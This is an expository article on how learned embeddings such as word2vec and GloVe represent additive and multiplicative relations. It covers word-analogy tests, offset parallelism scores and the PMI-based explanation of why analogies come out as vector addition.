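# How Learned Embeddings Represent Additive and Multiplicative Relations

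## What it means for an embedding to carry an additive or a multiplicative relation

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model uses to represent a word, a person or place, a quantity or an image. One can picture the vector as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) introduces the subject with the words "cat" and "feline", whose spelling doesn't show that they are near-synonyms. If their vectors are close together, a program can detect the similarity in meaning by measuring the distance between them.

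Single numbers in an embedding rarely mean much by themselves. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, note that what a vector represents also depends on its position relative to the others. A relation, such as that between a country and its capital, can then be described geometrically, by how the position of the capital's point depends on that of the country's. People use "multiplicative" for at least three different things, which makes it hard to assess the common view that embeddings capture additive relations well and multiplicative ones badly.

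### Operations on vectors

Let a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 2). Vectors add and subtract coordinate by coordinate, so a + b = (4, 3) and b − a = (−2, 1). The difference b − a is the *offset* from a to b, and adding it to a gives b. The *dot product* multiplies matching coordinates and sums the results, so a·b = 3·1 + 1·2 = 5. It is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. Here it is 5/(√10 × √5) ≈ 0.71, the cosine of the 45° angle between a and b. It ranges from 1 for vectors with the same direction to −1 for opposite ones.

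A *matrix* is a table of weights that turns one vector into another. Each coordinate of the output is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Matrices can stretch, rotate, reflect or flatten the space, but they leave the origin in place, whereas adding a vector moves every point the same distance in the same direction.

### Learning by prediction

The numbers in an embedding are learned rather than chosen by hand. The program word2vec, from 2013, learns them from running text. As Allen describes its best-known variant, every word gets two vectors, one for its role as a target and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. At each position in the text, the program takes the words near the target and mixes them with, say, 5 to 20 times as many words picked at random. It computes the dot product of the target's vector with the neighbour vector of each word in the mix, converts the result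 into a probability that the word is a real neighbour, and adjusts both vectors so that real neighbours score higher and random words lower. After training, one usually keeps only the target vectors.

This procedure gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. It does not reward a regular arrangement of *pairs* of words, so any such regularity is a by-product.

The same principle works for things other than words. In *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects*, Haluška, Solinas and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ring-shaped clouds of points, which they call donuts. The network compresses half of a ring's points into an embedding of 16 numbers, from which a second network, the decoder, must predict where the other half lie.

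### Relations as shifts

A relation is additive if a single vector r satisfies b ≈ a + r for every pair of embeddings (a, b) in the relation. For example, in the pairs (2, 1) → (2, 4), (5, 2) → (5, 5) and (1, 0) → (1, 3), every offset b − a is (0, 3), so r = (0, 3). In the textbook case, the offset from "man" to "king" also leads from "woman" to "queen". In real embeddings the offsets vary from pair to pair, so one can take their average as r and test whether a + r is closer to the correct b than to any other candidate.

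### Three senses of "multiplicative"

Knowledge graphs are databases of facts such as "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland". In work on them, a relation is called multiplicative if one *relation matrix* R turns the embedding a of the first member of every pair into the embedding b of the second, b ≈ Ra. For example, the matrix that swaps two coordinates turns (3, 1) into (1, 3) and (2, 5) into (5, 2). The offsets, (−2, 2) and (3, −3), point in opposite directions, so adding a single fixed vector can't replace this matrix. Some models use both a matrix and an added vector, as *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* (2019) notes.

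*Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017) describes the linear map as a weaker assumption than the shift. With embeddings of 300 numbers, a shift has 300 adjustable values and a matrix has 90,000, so success with a matrix is easy to overrate. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues use a still more general definition, in which two matrices L and R satisfy La + Rb = 0 for exactly the pairs (a, b) in the relation. They fitted such matrices to 40 word relations in three models. The error was zero in all three models for inflections, such as singular and plural, and for derivations, such as adding a suffix. It averaged 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic facts and 0.81 to 0.92 for lexical relations such as part and whole.

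However, the researchers measured these errors on the same pairs they used to fit the matrices, about a hundred for a typical one-to-one relation. A 300 × 300 matrix can map a hundred vectors exactly to any hundred targets, even randomly shuffled ones, as long as none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others. An error of zero is therefore weak evidence when each word has a single partner. A better test is to keep some pairs out of the fitting and check the matrix on those. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, did this with the language model GPT-J. Matrices estimated from other pairs reproduced the model's output in 90% of cases across 14 relations between word forms, which adding a fixed vector could not do. Their matrices map a middle layer of the model to its last layer, so they describe a step in a computation and only indirectly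 the layout of a single embedding space.

In its second sense, "multiplicative" refers to a *product of quantities*, such as y = 2x or z = xy. Doubling is easier to represent because its factor is fixed. If the embedding of a number is the number itself, the relation matrix for doubling is the 1 × 1 matrix (2). In z = xy, both factors vary, so the effect of changing x depends on y. Raising x from 3 to 4 adds 4 to the product when y = 4 and 10 when y = 10. No fixed shift can reproduce this, and neither can a fixed matrix acting on (x, y), since a matrix can only form weighted sums of x and y.

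The third sense is *interaction*. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines it as a joint effect that differs from the sum of the individual effects, and gives the example of smoking and asbestos as causes of lung cancer. If P₀₀ is the outcome with neither of two attributes, P₁₀ and P₀₁ are the outcomes with one of them, and P₁₁ is the outcome with both, the interaction is (P₁₁ − P₁₀) − (P₀₁ − P₀₀). This expression appears in *The geometry of G × E*, a study of how genes and environment act together. If the outcome is 1 with neither attribute, 2 with either one and 4 with both, the interaction is (4 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 1, because the outcome with both would be 3 if the effects were additive. These four values are the products 1×1, 2×1, 1×2 and 2×2, so a product of quantities is one source of interaction. Colour and shape can also interact, even though they are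 not quantities that can be multiplied. When the four P's are embeddings, the same expression is a vector, and it is zero if the four points form a parallelogram.

### Coordinates and homomorphisms

Whether a relation is additive depends on the coordinates used to write it. The table shows two relations between numbers, first with each number x encoded as x itself and then as log₂ x.

| Relation | Pair | Offset in x | Offset in log₂ x |
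|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1 → 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling | 4 → 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Doubling | 16 → 32 | 16 | 1 |
| Adding 4 | 1 → 5 | 4 | 2.32 |
| Adding 4 | 4 → 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Adding 4 | 16 → 20 | 4 | 0.32 |

Doubling a number shifts its representation by a constant amount if the model stores logarithms, and adding 4 does so if the model stores the numbers themselves. The pair 4 → 8 fits both relations, so it does not distinguish them.

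The right-hand column relies on the identity log(xy) = log x + log y. In base 10, log 3 ≈ 0.477 and log 4 ≈ 0.602, and their sum, 1.079, is approximately log 12. Slide rules multiply this way, by laying two lengths end to end. An encoding is called a *homomorphism* if it turns an operation on the things encoded, here multiplication, into a fixed and simple operation on their codes, here addition. The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, and there is no comparably simple rule for log(x + y). But an embedding has many coordinates, so it could hold x in one and log x in another.

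Haluška and colleagues state a strong form of the popular view, that "no additive code can represent a product". Their evidence comes from the donuts. They start from a ring A, change one property to obtain B and another to obtain C, and predict the embedding of the ring with both changes by adding the embeddings of B and C and subtracting that of A. The prediction error is 3.1% of the length of the true vector for horizontal and vertical position, and 4.2% for vertical position and width, both close to the 3.9% that sampling noise alone produces. The absolute thickness of a ring is its radius times its relative width, and when they raise horizontal position, radius and relative width together, the error is 24% against a noise floor of 5.6%, and the decoded ring is visibly too thin.

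The measurement shows only that addition failed in the coordinates this particular network had learned, so it does not support such a general statement. For a ring with radius 1 and relative width 0.2, doubling either value raises the thickness from 0.2 to 0.4. Doubling both raises it to 0.8, but adding the two separate increases predicts 0.6. Addition in an embedding that stored radius and absolute thickness would therefore produce a ring that is too thin, as in the experiment. If the embedding stored radius and relative width instead, addition would be exact, and the decoder could multiply the two to get the thickness. Storing the logarithm of the thickness would also work.

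Experimental psychologists have long known about this difficulty. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) returns to a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus, who explained why rescaling the measured variable can remove an interaction as long as the lines in its graph do not cross. For example, the outcomes 1, 2, 2 and 4 show an interaction, but their base-2 logarithms, 0, 1, 1 and 2, are additive.

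Some interactions cannot be made additive by any rescaling that preserves the order of the values. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of the exclusive or, in which a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another, so the outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 0. A code that drops the order can still make the effects add up. If 0 is placed at the top of a circle and 1 at the bottom, the exclusive or becomes an addition of half-turns, since two half-turns lead back to the start.

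Geneticists and psychologists can choose the scale on which they analyse their data, but training determines an embedding's coordinates, and researchers have to find out by experiment which ones it produced.

### New combinations and new values

A relation that holds throughout the training data may still fail on two kinds of input outside it. The first kind combines familiar parts in a new way, as when a model trained on red cubes, red spheres and blue spheres has to represent a blue cube. The second kind has a value beyond the training range. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, give the example of a cannon whose test shots all had velocities between 30 and 60, while the target requires 65.

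*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) formally defines two terms. An input with two parts (x₁, x₂) is *out-of-combination* when the training data cover the value of x₁ and the value of x₂, but not necessarily together. It is *out-of-support* when it lies anywhere outside the region that the training data cover. Under these definitions, a new combination is a special case of the out-of-support problem, and a velocity of 65 is a harder case.

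With additive structure, the embedding of a new combination can be computed from known ones. If the offset from red to blue is the same for every shape, the embedding of the blue cube is that of the red cube plus that of the blue sphere minus that of the red sphere. The training data alone don't determine the answer for the cannon's velocity of 65 because, as Ousherovitch and Wang point out, infinitely many functions agree on the training range and disagree beyond it. Netanyahu and colleagues solve this problem in some cases by rewriting the new value as a starting point plus a step. For the cannon, these would be 60 and 5, which both occur in training but never together. Their guarantee requires, among other things, that the true function be a dot product of one vector for the step and another for the starting point.

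### A testable form of the claim

A suitable recoding can make many relations additive, so a fair test must use the embeddings as trained and allow only one simple operation. For additive relations, the popular claim predicts that adding a vector r, estimated from some pairs, to a gives the correct b in held-out pairs, including those with new combinations or values outside the range of the original pairs. For multiplicative relations, it predicts that the matching operation fails the same test, whether it is a relation matrix, a multiplication of quantities or a term for the joint effect of two attributes.

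There is evidence for the additive half, at least for new combinations. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025), sums of parts predicted sentence embeddings for unseen combinations of concepts far better than chance pairings did. There is already evidence against the other half. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), a purely additive description of scene embeddings was enough to recognise single concepts but not objects, and the models that handled unseen combinations were those whose embeddings had a simple multiplicative structure. Each sense of "multiplicative" needs its own test, because a matrix may capture a relation that a shift cannot, a logarithm may turn a product into a sum, and some interactions remain under every rescaling.

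## Word analogies: which relations are parallel offsets

The common view of additive relations comes from word analogies. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig found the "king" and "queen" example in vectors from an older type of neural network. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) then introduced word2vec and a large set of questions for measuring the effect.

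### The analogy test

An analogy question consists of two pairs of words with the same relation, a : a* and b : b*, with the last word missing. In "big is to biggest as small is to what?", a is "big", a* is "biggest", b is "small" and b* is "smallest". A program answers in three steps:

1. Compute x = b − a + a*, which adds the offset from a to a* to the vector b.
2. Remove the question words a, a* and b from the list of possible answers.
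3. Choose the remaining word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to x.

Real offsets vary, and x rarely lands exactly on b*, so the third step looks for the closest word. Only b* counts as correct, so returning a synonym is a mistake.

Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs for 14 relations by hand and combined them into 19,544 questions, now known as the Google set. Of these, 8,869 are semantic, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 are syntactic, such as plurals and past tenses. For example, they formed about 2,500 questions by pairing 68 large American cities with their states. Their best vectors had 1,000 numbers each and were learned from six billion words of news text. With these vectors and a vocabulary of a million words, they answered 66.1% of the semantic and 65.1% of the syntactic questions correctly. Some wrong answers were near misses. Given the pair "copper"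 and "Cu", the method correctly returned "Zn" for "zinc" but returned "plutonium" for "uranium".

### Adding or multiplying similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the test in a form that makes its behaviour easier to understand. If all word vectors have length 1, the best answer is the word w with the highest value of

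cos(w, b) − cos(w, a) + cos(w, a*).

The answer should therefore be similar to b and a* and dissimilar to a. They named this rule 3CosAdd.

One large term can decide the sum. Levy and Goldberg illustrate this with "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", using count-based vectors, in which each coordinate records how strongly a word is associated with one neighbouring word. Each candidate's score is its similarity to Baghdad, minus its similarity to London, plus its similarity to England. The Iraqi city of Mosul scores 0.244 − 0.031 + 0.031 = 0.244, and the correct answer, Iraq, scores 0.206 − 0.038 + 0.049 = 0.217. Mosul scores higher because it is more similar to Baghdad, even though Iraq is more similar to England.

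Their alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies the two similarities that should be high and divides by the one that should be low:

cos(w, b) × cos(w, a*) / (cos(w, a) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Iraq now scores 0.259 and Mosul 0.236, because a product depends on ratios and Iraq is 1.6 times as similar to England as Mosul is. On the Google set, the new rule raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7% for word2vec embeddings and from 45.1% to 68.2% for count-based vectors.

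3CosMul multiplies three similarity scores after training and leaves the embeddings and their offsets unchanged. Despite its name, it contains no relation matrix, product of quantities or interaction between attributes, so its success is not evidence that embeddings represent multiplicative relations in any of these senses. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum of log-similarities. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) leaves 3CosMul out of a comparison of ways to represent relations because the rule doesn't produce a separate representation of the relation.

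### Accuracy by relation

The overall scores hide large differences. Mahadevan and Chandar (2015), in *Reasoning about Linguistic Regularities in Word Embeddings using Matrix Manifolds*, applied both rules to word2vec embeddings of 500 numbers trained on Wikipedia, and obtained these results on the Google set:

| Relation | Example | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to nationality | Switzerland → Swiss | 92.5% | 95.3% |
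| Capital to country, common | Athens → Greece | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Participle to past tense | walking → walked | 84.3% | 93.8% |
| Verb to third person | speak → speaks | 82.5% | 91.7% |
| Noun to plural | dollar → dollars | 80.0% | 90.2% |
| Verb to participle | think → thinking | 80.0% | 92.3% |
| Adjective to comparative | great → greater | 73.5% | 88.8% |
| Male to female | brother → sister | 69.4% | 81.4% |
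| Capital to country, all | Astana → Kazakhstan | 51.3% | 80.4% |
| Adjective to opposite | ethical → unethical | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Adjective to superlative | easy → easiest | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Adjective to adverb | rapid → rapidly | 30.5% | 39.9% |
| Country to currency | Angola → kwanza | 18.6% | 15.2% |
| City to US state | Chicago → Illinois | 7.6% | 43.1% |

Accuracy on an individual relation depends heavily on training. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) also tested word2vec embeddings with 3CosAdd, and found that accuracy for cities and states ranged from 42% to 69% depending on how many neighbouring words were considered in training. Currencies and adverbs were among the weak relations there too.

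The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Anna Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016, covers a wider range of relations. It has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, in four types: inflection, derivation, encyclopedic facts (countries and capitals, animals and their sounds) and lexicographic relations (synonyms, antonyms). Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar ran 3CosAdd on it in *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), using the word2vec embeddings that Google had trained on news. Accuracy was 68.6% for inflection, 15.8% for derivation, 19.8% for encyclopedic facts and 6.3% for lexicographic relations. The high scores of 2013 therefore depended a good deal on which relations were tested.

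### Correct answers without parallel offsets

The second step of the test, which excludes the question words as answers, strongly affects the results. When Linzen left it out, the word closest to x was b in 93% of the questions and a* in another 5%. On BATS, Fournier and colleagues found that allowing the question words as answers cut accuracy from 68.6% to 9.9% for inflection, and to less than 1% for derivation and lexicographic relations. Accuracy on encyclopedic relations stayed at about 20%, probably because some of these pairs have the same answer. If two countries share a language, for example, a* and b* are the same word, so the second step removes the correct answer.

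A short calculation shows why b wins so often. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and that the offsets a* − a and b* − b are equally long. Let s be the cosine similarity between b and b*, and c the cosine similarity between the two offsets. To see whether x is closer to b* or to b, take its dot product with b* − b:

x·(b* − b) = b·(b* − b) + (a* − a)·(b* − b) = (s − 1) + c(2 − 2s) = (1 − s)(2c − 1).

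This is positive only if c is greater than 0.5. The correct word therefore beats b only if the two offsets point within 60° of each other, however similar b and b* are. Fournier and colleagues derived a more general version of this condition and measured an average c of only 0.295 for inflection and less for the other types. They also found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors, which rules out short offsets as the reason x stays near b.

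Once b is excluded as an answer, its neighbours are the next candidates, and b* is often the nearest of them. "Screaming" is close to "scream" whatever the direction of the offset. To test how much this matters, Linzen ignored a and a* and returned the nearest neighbour of b, which was correct for 70% of the plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the right plural in 45% of cases. Over the whole Google set, 3CosAdd reached 60%, the nearest neighbour of b about 24%, and the word closest to a* + b about 31%. So roughly half of 3CosAdd's accuracy can be reached without a, and therefore without any offset. The other half is harder to explain this way, since 3CosAdd beat these baselines on every relation.

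Linzen also ran the questions backwards. The offset from Illinois to Chicago is the offset from Chicago to Illinois with the sign changed, so the direction should make no difference if the test measured only how parallel the offsets are. But accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for cities and states, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. Several cities belong to the same state, and their offsets to it can't all be equal, which could help explain the first drop. It doesn't explain the second, because capitals and countries match one to one. Across relations, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which suggests that the crowding of words around b causes much of the change in accuracy.

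Levy and Goldberg had already tried the opposite approach, choosing the word w whose offset w − b is most parallel to a* − a, however far w is from b. Accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. They explain that for "man is to woman as king is to what?", many feminine words lie in the right direction, but most have nothing to do with royalty. The offsets of true pairs may still be roughly parallel, but in a vocabulary of almost 190,000 words, some wrong candidate usually has an offset that is closer to parallel than the right answer's.

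### Measuring parallelism directly

Fournier and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that don't involve searching for a word. The *offset concentration score* of a relation is the average cosine similarity between the offsets of its pairs. It is 1 if all offsets are parallel, and was 0.000 for pairs of random words.

Offsets can have a high concentration even if they don't connect the right pairs. Let France be at (1, 1), China at (1, 3), Paris at (11, 1) and Beijing at (11, 3). Both true offsets are (10, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1. If the capitals are swapped, the offsets are (10, 2) and (10, −2), and their similarity is still 0.92, because the countries are in one region and the capitals are in another, far away. If Paris were at (2, 1) and Beijing at (2, 3), swapping them would reduce the similarity from 1 to −0.6.

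The *pairing consistency score* corrects for this. The researchers keep the first words of a relation in place and shuffle the second words, 50 times over, so that France may go with Beijing. They then compare the similarities between true offsets with those between shuffled ones. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's word2vec embeddings gave the following averages on BATS:

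| Relation type | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The two scores differ most for encyclopedic facts. The offsets for these facts are more concentrated than those for derivation, but they remain almost as concentrated after shuffling, so most of the effect comes from countries being near countries and capitals near capitals. *Relational Word Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2019) describes a resulting error, in which an earlier model accepted both Berlin and Moscow as the capital of Germany because the two cities have similar vectors.

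Even inflectional offsets are far from parallel. Their cosine similarity of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73°. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) conclude that offsets within a relation are generally closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than chance. Offsets align better with their average than with each other. By a formula from Fournier and colleagues, the typical inflectional offset has a cosine similarity of about 0.56 to the average of all 50, an angle of 56°. Unrelated offsets would reach 0.14, since each one is part of the average. Consistent with this, Mikolov and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points of accuracy in 2013 by averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one.

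The embeddings also rank differently on the direct scores than on analogy questions. ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines text with a database of general knowledge, has the highest pairing consistency of the six embeddings that Fournier and colleagues compared, with 0.924 for inflection and 0.805 for derivation. But its accuracy on the corresponding analogy questions is 36% and 6%, lower than word2vec's in both cases. The six include the input embeddings of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. GPT-2's are the only ones with more consistent offsets for derivation (0.732) than for inflection (0.651). None of the six exceeds 0.552 for lexicographic relations.

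These measurements support the additive claim mainly for word inflections, whose offsets share a direction specific to each relation. Derivations show this to a lesser degree, and the evidence is weak for facts and for relations such as synonymy.

### Rotations instead of offsets

If the offsets of a relation are not parallel, some other simple operation might still map each word to its partner. Ethayarajh tested *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect the space, for example by swapping two coordinates, and so preserve all lengths and angles.

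How Ethayarajh obtained the matrices limits what the result can show. He averaged the offsets of all pairs in a relation to get a vector r, added r to the vectors of 2,000 random words, and computed the orthogonal matrix that came closest to turning the original vectors into the shifted ones. A second version allowed any matrix. In both versions the matrix imitates the shift, which is possible for points away from the origin. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) turns every point (x, 1) into (x + 3, 1).

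With embeddings from GloVe, another program that learns from text, average accuracy on the 14 relations of the Google set was 78.2% for the shift, 76.1% for the orthogonal matrix and 79.8% for the unrestricted matrix. All three were scored on the same pairs used to calculate r. Nearly all of the unrestricted matrix's lead over the shift comes from currencies, where it reached 46.7% against 26.7%. The set has only about 30 currency pairs, so this is a difference of six words, and without the currencies the lead shrinks to 0.3 percentage points. For cities and states, the orthogonal matrix reached 52.9%, against 92.6% for the shift.

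The experiment shows that a good analogy score does not prove that a relation is a shift, since a rotation scores almost as well. But it provides little evidence about relations whose offsets are not parallel, because these matrices reproduce the average offset, which summarizes such relations poorly. Ethayarajh had a good reason to use the average, since most relations in the set have fewer than 250 pairs, too few to fit a large matrix directly without overfitting.

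Mahadevan and Chandar kept the shift and changed the measure of similarity instead. For each relation, they computed the subspace (set of directions) in which the first words of its pairs vary most, and another for the second words. They used these subspaces to weight the dimensions when comparing vectors. With 3CosAdd, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 89.3% for adverbs and from 7.6% to 46.0% for cities and states. But the weights come from lists of words in the two categories, so part of the gain may come from information about what kind of word the answer should be.

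Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2017), in *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, used held-out pairs to test 401 relations between named entities, such as people, countries and organisations, from the knowledge graph Freebase. They compared the average offset with a small neural network, which can learn non-linear relations. They scored both methods by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the correct answer is the closest to the prediction, 1/2 when it is the second closest, and so on. The average offset scored 0.16 and the network 0.23, while always listing the most frequent answers first scored 0.08. Gupta and colleagues conclude that relations between entities are "generally not represented additively".

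Offsets can fail for different reasons. For a country's continent, the average offset did no better than the frequency baseline (0.29), but the network reached 0.77, so the embeddings contained the information and the offset was the wrong operation for extracting it. For capitals, the offset did better than the network. It correctly gave Caracas for Venezuela, where the network gave Quito, but it also gave Nepal as the capital of Nepal, the same error that the exclusion rule hides in the analogy test. For a country's disputed territories, both scored 0.01. One country has many correct answers for this relation, and a model that predicts a single point tends to place it somewhere between them. Some relations with only one partner per entity also failed, such as the one between a country and a currency it formerly used. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to texts expressing the relation through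 specific phrases, which word2vec's training hardly picks up, rather than through characteristic single words. If so, using a different operation on the finished embeddings would not help much.

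## Why word analogies come out as addition

Word inflections show parallel offsets in word2vec embeddings to some degree, although nothing in the training rewards them. Most explanations start from how often words appear near each other, since word2vec learns from these frequencies. If separate features of a word multiply the frequencies, and training fits the logarithms of the frequencies, the features add up in the embedding.

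### Co-occurrence ratios and PMI

Let P(i) be the share of a text that consists of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that a random pair of neighbouring words consists of i and j. "Neighbouring" usually means within 5 to 10 words of each other. If words occurred independently, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The *co-occurrence ratio*

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))

therefore measures how much more often i and j occur together than they would by chance. Its logarithm is their *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). For example, if i makes up 1% of the text and j makes up 2%, one would expect 0.02% of pairs to consist of i and j. If the true figure is 0.08%, M is 4 and the PMI is log 4 ≈ 1.39, using natural logarithms. The PMI is negative for words that occur together less often than by chance.

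PMI values can themselves serve as an embedding, with one coordinate for each possible neighbour. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, explains why subtraction works for such vectors. Write P(j | i) for the probability of finding j near i. Then PMI(i, j) = log(P(j | i)/P(j)), and P(j) cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's:

PMI(woman, j) − PMI(man, j) = log(P(j | woman)/P(j | man)).

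The offset from "man" to "woman" is therefore a list of log-ratios, one for each neighbour j. The ratio is about 1, and its logarithm about 0, for neighbours such as "sleep" and "food", but the ratio is far from 1 for "dress" or "Henry". If the ratios for "queen" and "king" are the same as those for "woman" and "man", the two offsets are identical and the four words form a parallelogram.

Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning, who developed GloVe, proposed this *ratio condition* in 2014. The condition doesn't explain why the ratios should agree, or why the parallelogram should still appear in an embedding with only a few hundred coordinates.

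### How word2vec and GloVe approximate PMI

Word2vec never calculates a PMI value. But Levy and Goldberg showed in another article of 2014 that its training goal leads there, in four steps:

1. For each real neighbour of a target word, the program draws k random words. Over the whole text, i and j come up as real neighbours in proportion to P(i, j), and as a random pair in proportion to kP(i)P(j), provided the program draws words according to their frequency.
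2. The odds that a given pair (i, j) is real are therefore M(i, j)/k.
3. The program estimates these odds as exp(wᵢ·cⱼ), where wᵢ is the target vector of i and cⱼ the neighbour vector of j.
4. The estimate is best when it equals the true odds, so that wᵢ·cⱼ = PMI(i, j) − log k.

In the example above, with k = 5, there are four real pairs for every five random ones, so the ideal dot product is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22, which is 1.39 − 1.61.

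GloVe fits wᵢ·cⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ to the logarithm of the number of times words i and j occur together, where bᵢ and bⱼ are adjustable numbers for the two words. If bᵢ and bⱼ equal the logarithms of the word frequencies, up to a constant, the dot product is again the PMI. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) points out that they can take other values, so GloVe has more freedom than word2vec.

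Rewriting a table as dot products of vectors is a form of *factorisation*. It can only be approximate here, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a table of 100 million entries, but two vectors of 300 numbers per word contain only 6 million numbers in total.

To see which part of the table survives, one can write a symmetric table as a sum of patterns:

M(i, j) = λ₁v₁(i)v₁(j) + λ₂v₂(i)v₂(j) + …

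Each pattern v, or *eigenvector*, assigns one number to every word. Its weight λ, the *eigenvalue*, measures how much it contributes to the table. The best embedding with K coordinates keeps the K patterns with the largest weights, and the coordinates of word i are √λ₁v₁(i), √λ₂v₂(i) and so on.

Levy and Goldberg's argument assumed embeddings with as many coordinates as necessary. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a later result for short embeddings. According to that result, models like word2vec learn the leading patterns of a table with entries 2(M − 1)/(M + 1). These entries are close to log M when M is near 1. For M = 2, for example, the entry is 0.67 and log M is 0.69. For words that never occur together, the entry is −2, whereas log M would be minus infinity.

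### Words as lists of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derive the ratio condition from a simple model of vocabulary. Each word is a list of d attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not royal, noun or adjective. Each attribute has the value +1 or −1, and at first every combination of values is a word.

The central assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. M(i, j) is then a product of d factors, one per attribute, each depending only on the two words' values for that attribute. In the simplest version, where both values are equally common, the factor for attribute k is 1 + sₖ if the two words agree and 1 − sₖ if they differ. The number sₖ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute.

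"King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so dividing M(queen, j) by M(king, j) cancels every factor except the one for gender. Dividing M(woman, j) by M(man, j) leaves the same factor, so the ratio condition holds.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum of one term per attribute. If a and b are the values of attribute k in the two words, its term is

δₖ + γₖab, with γₖ = ½ log((1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)),

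where δₖ is the same for all words. The PMI table therefore consists of a constant and one pattern for each attribute, which lists the attribute's value for every word. In the embedding, each attribute has its own coordinate, equal to √γₖ for words with the value +1 and −√γₖ for words with the value −1. Switching the attribute from −1 to +1 adds 2√γₖ to this coordinate, whatever the word's other attributes are. All parallelograms are exact, however strong or weak the attributes, and d + 1 coordinates are enough. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the formulas gain extra terms, but the coordinates remain weighted sums of the attributes plus a constant, so the result still holds.

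### The example with four words

The smallest case has two attributes, royalty and gender. Korchinski and colleagues assign "man" the values (−1, −1), "woman" (−1, 1), "king" (1, −1) and "queen" (1, 1). Let the strength of royalty be s₁ = 0.64 and that of gender s₂ = 0.25, which have convenient square roots. "Man" and "king" agree on gender and differ in royalty, so M = (1 − 0.64)(1 + 0.25) = 0.45. The full table is:

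| M | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.05 | 1.23 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| woman | 1.23 | 2.05 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| king | 0.45 | 0.27 | 2.05 | 1.23 |
| queen | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 2.05 |

In the first column, going from "man" to "woman" multiplies the entry by 0.6 (1.23/2.05), as does going from "king" to "queen" (0.27/0.45). The differences, however, are −0.82 and −0.18. The rows therefore form a parallelogram in log M, where both steps add log 0.6 ≈ −0.51, but not in M itself.

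The embeddings behave in the same way. Factorising M into three coordinates gives the following vectors, after dropping a common factor of 2 from the published coordinates:

| Word | Coordinates | With s₁ = 0.64, s₂ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, −√s₁, −√s₂) | (1, −0.8, −0.5) |
| woman | (1, −√s₁, +√s₂) | (1, −0.8, 0.5) |
| king | (1, +√s₁, −√s₂) | (1, 0.8, −0.5) |
| queen | (1, +√s₁, +√s₂) | (1, 0.8, 0.5) |

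King − man + woman equals (1, 0.8, 0.5), the vector for "queen". With only the first two coordinates, "king" and "queen" would be the same point, because the embedding would represent royalty but not gender.

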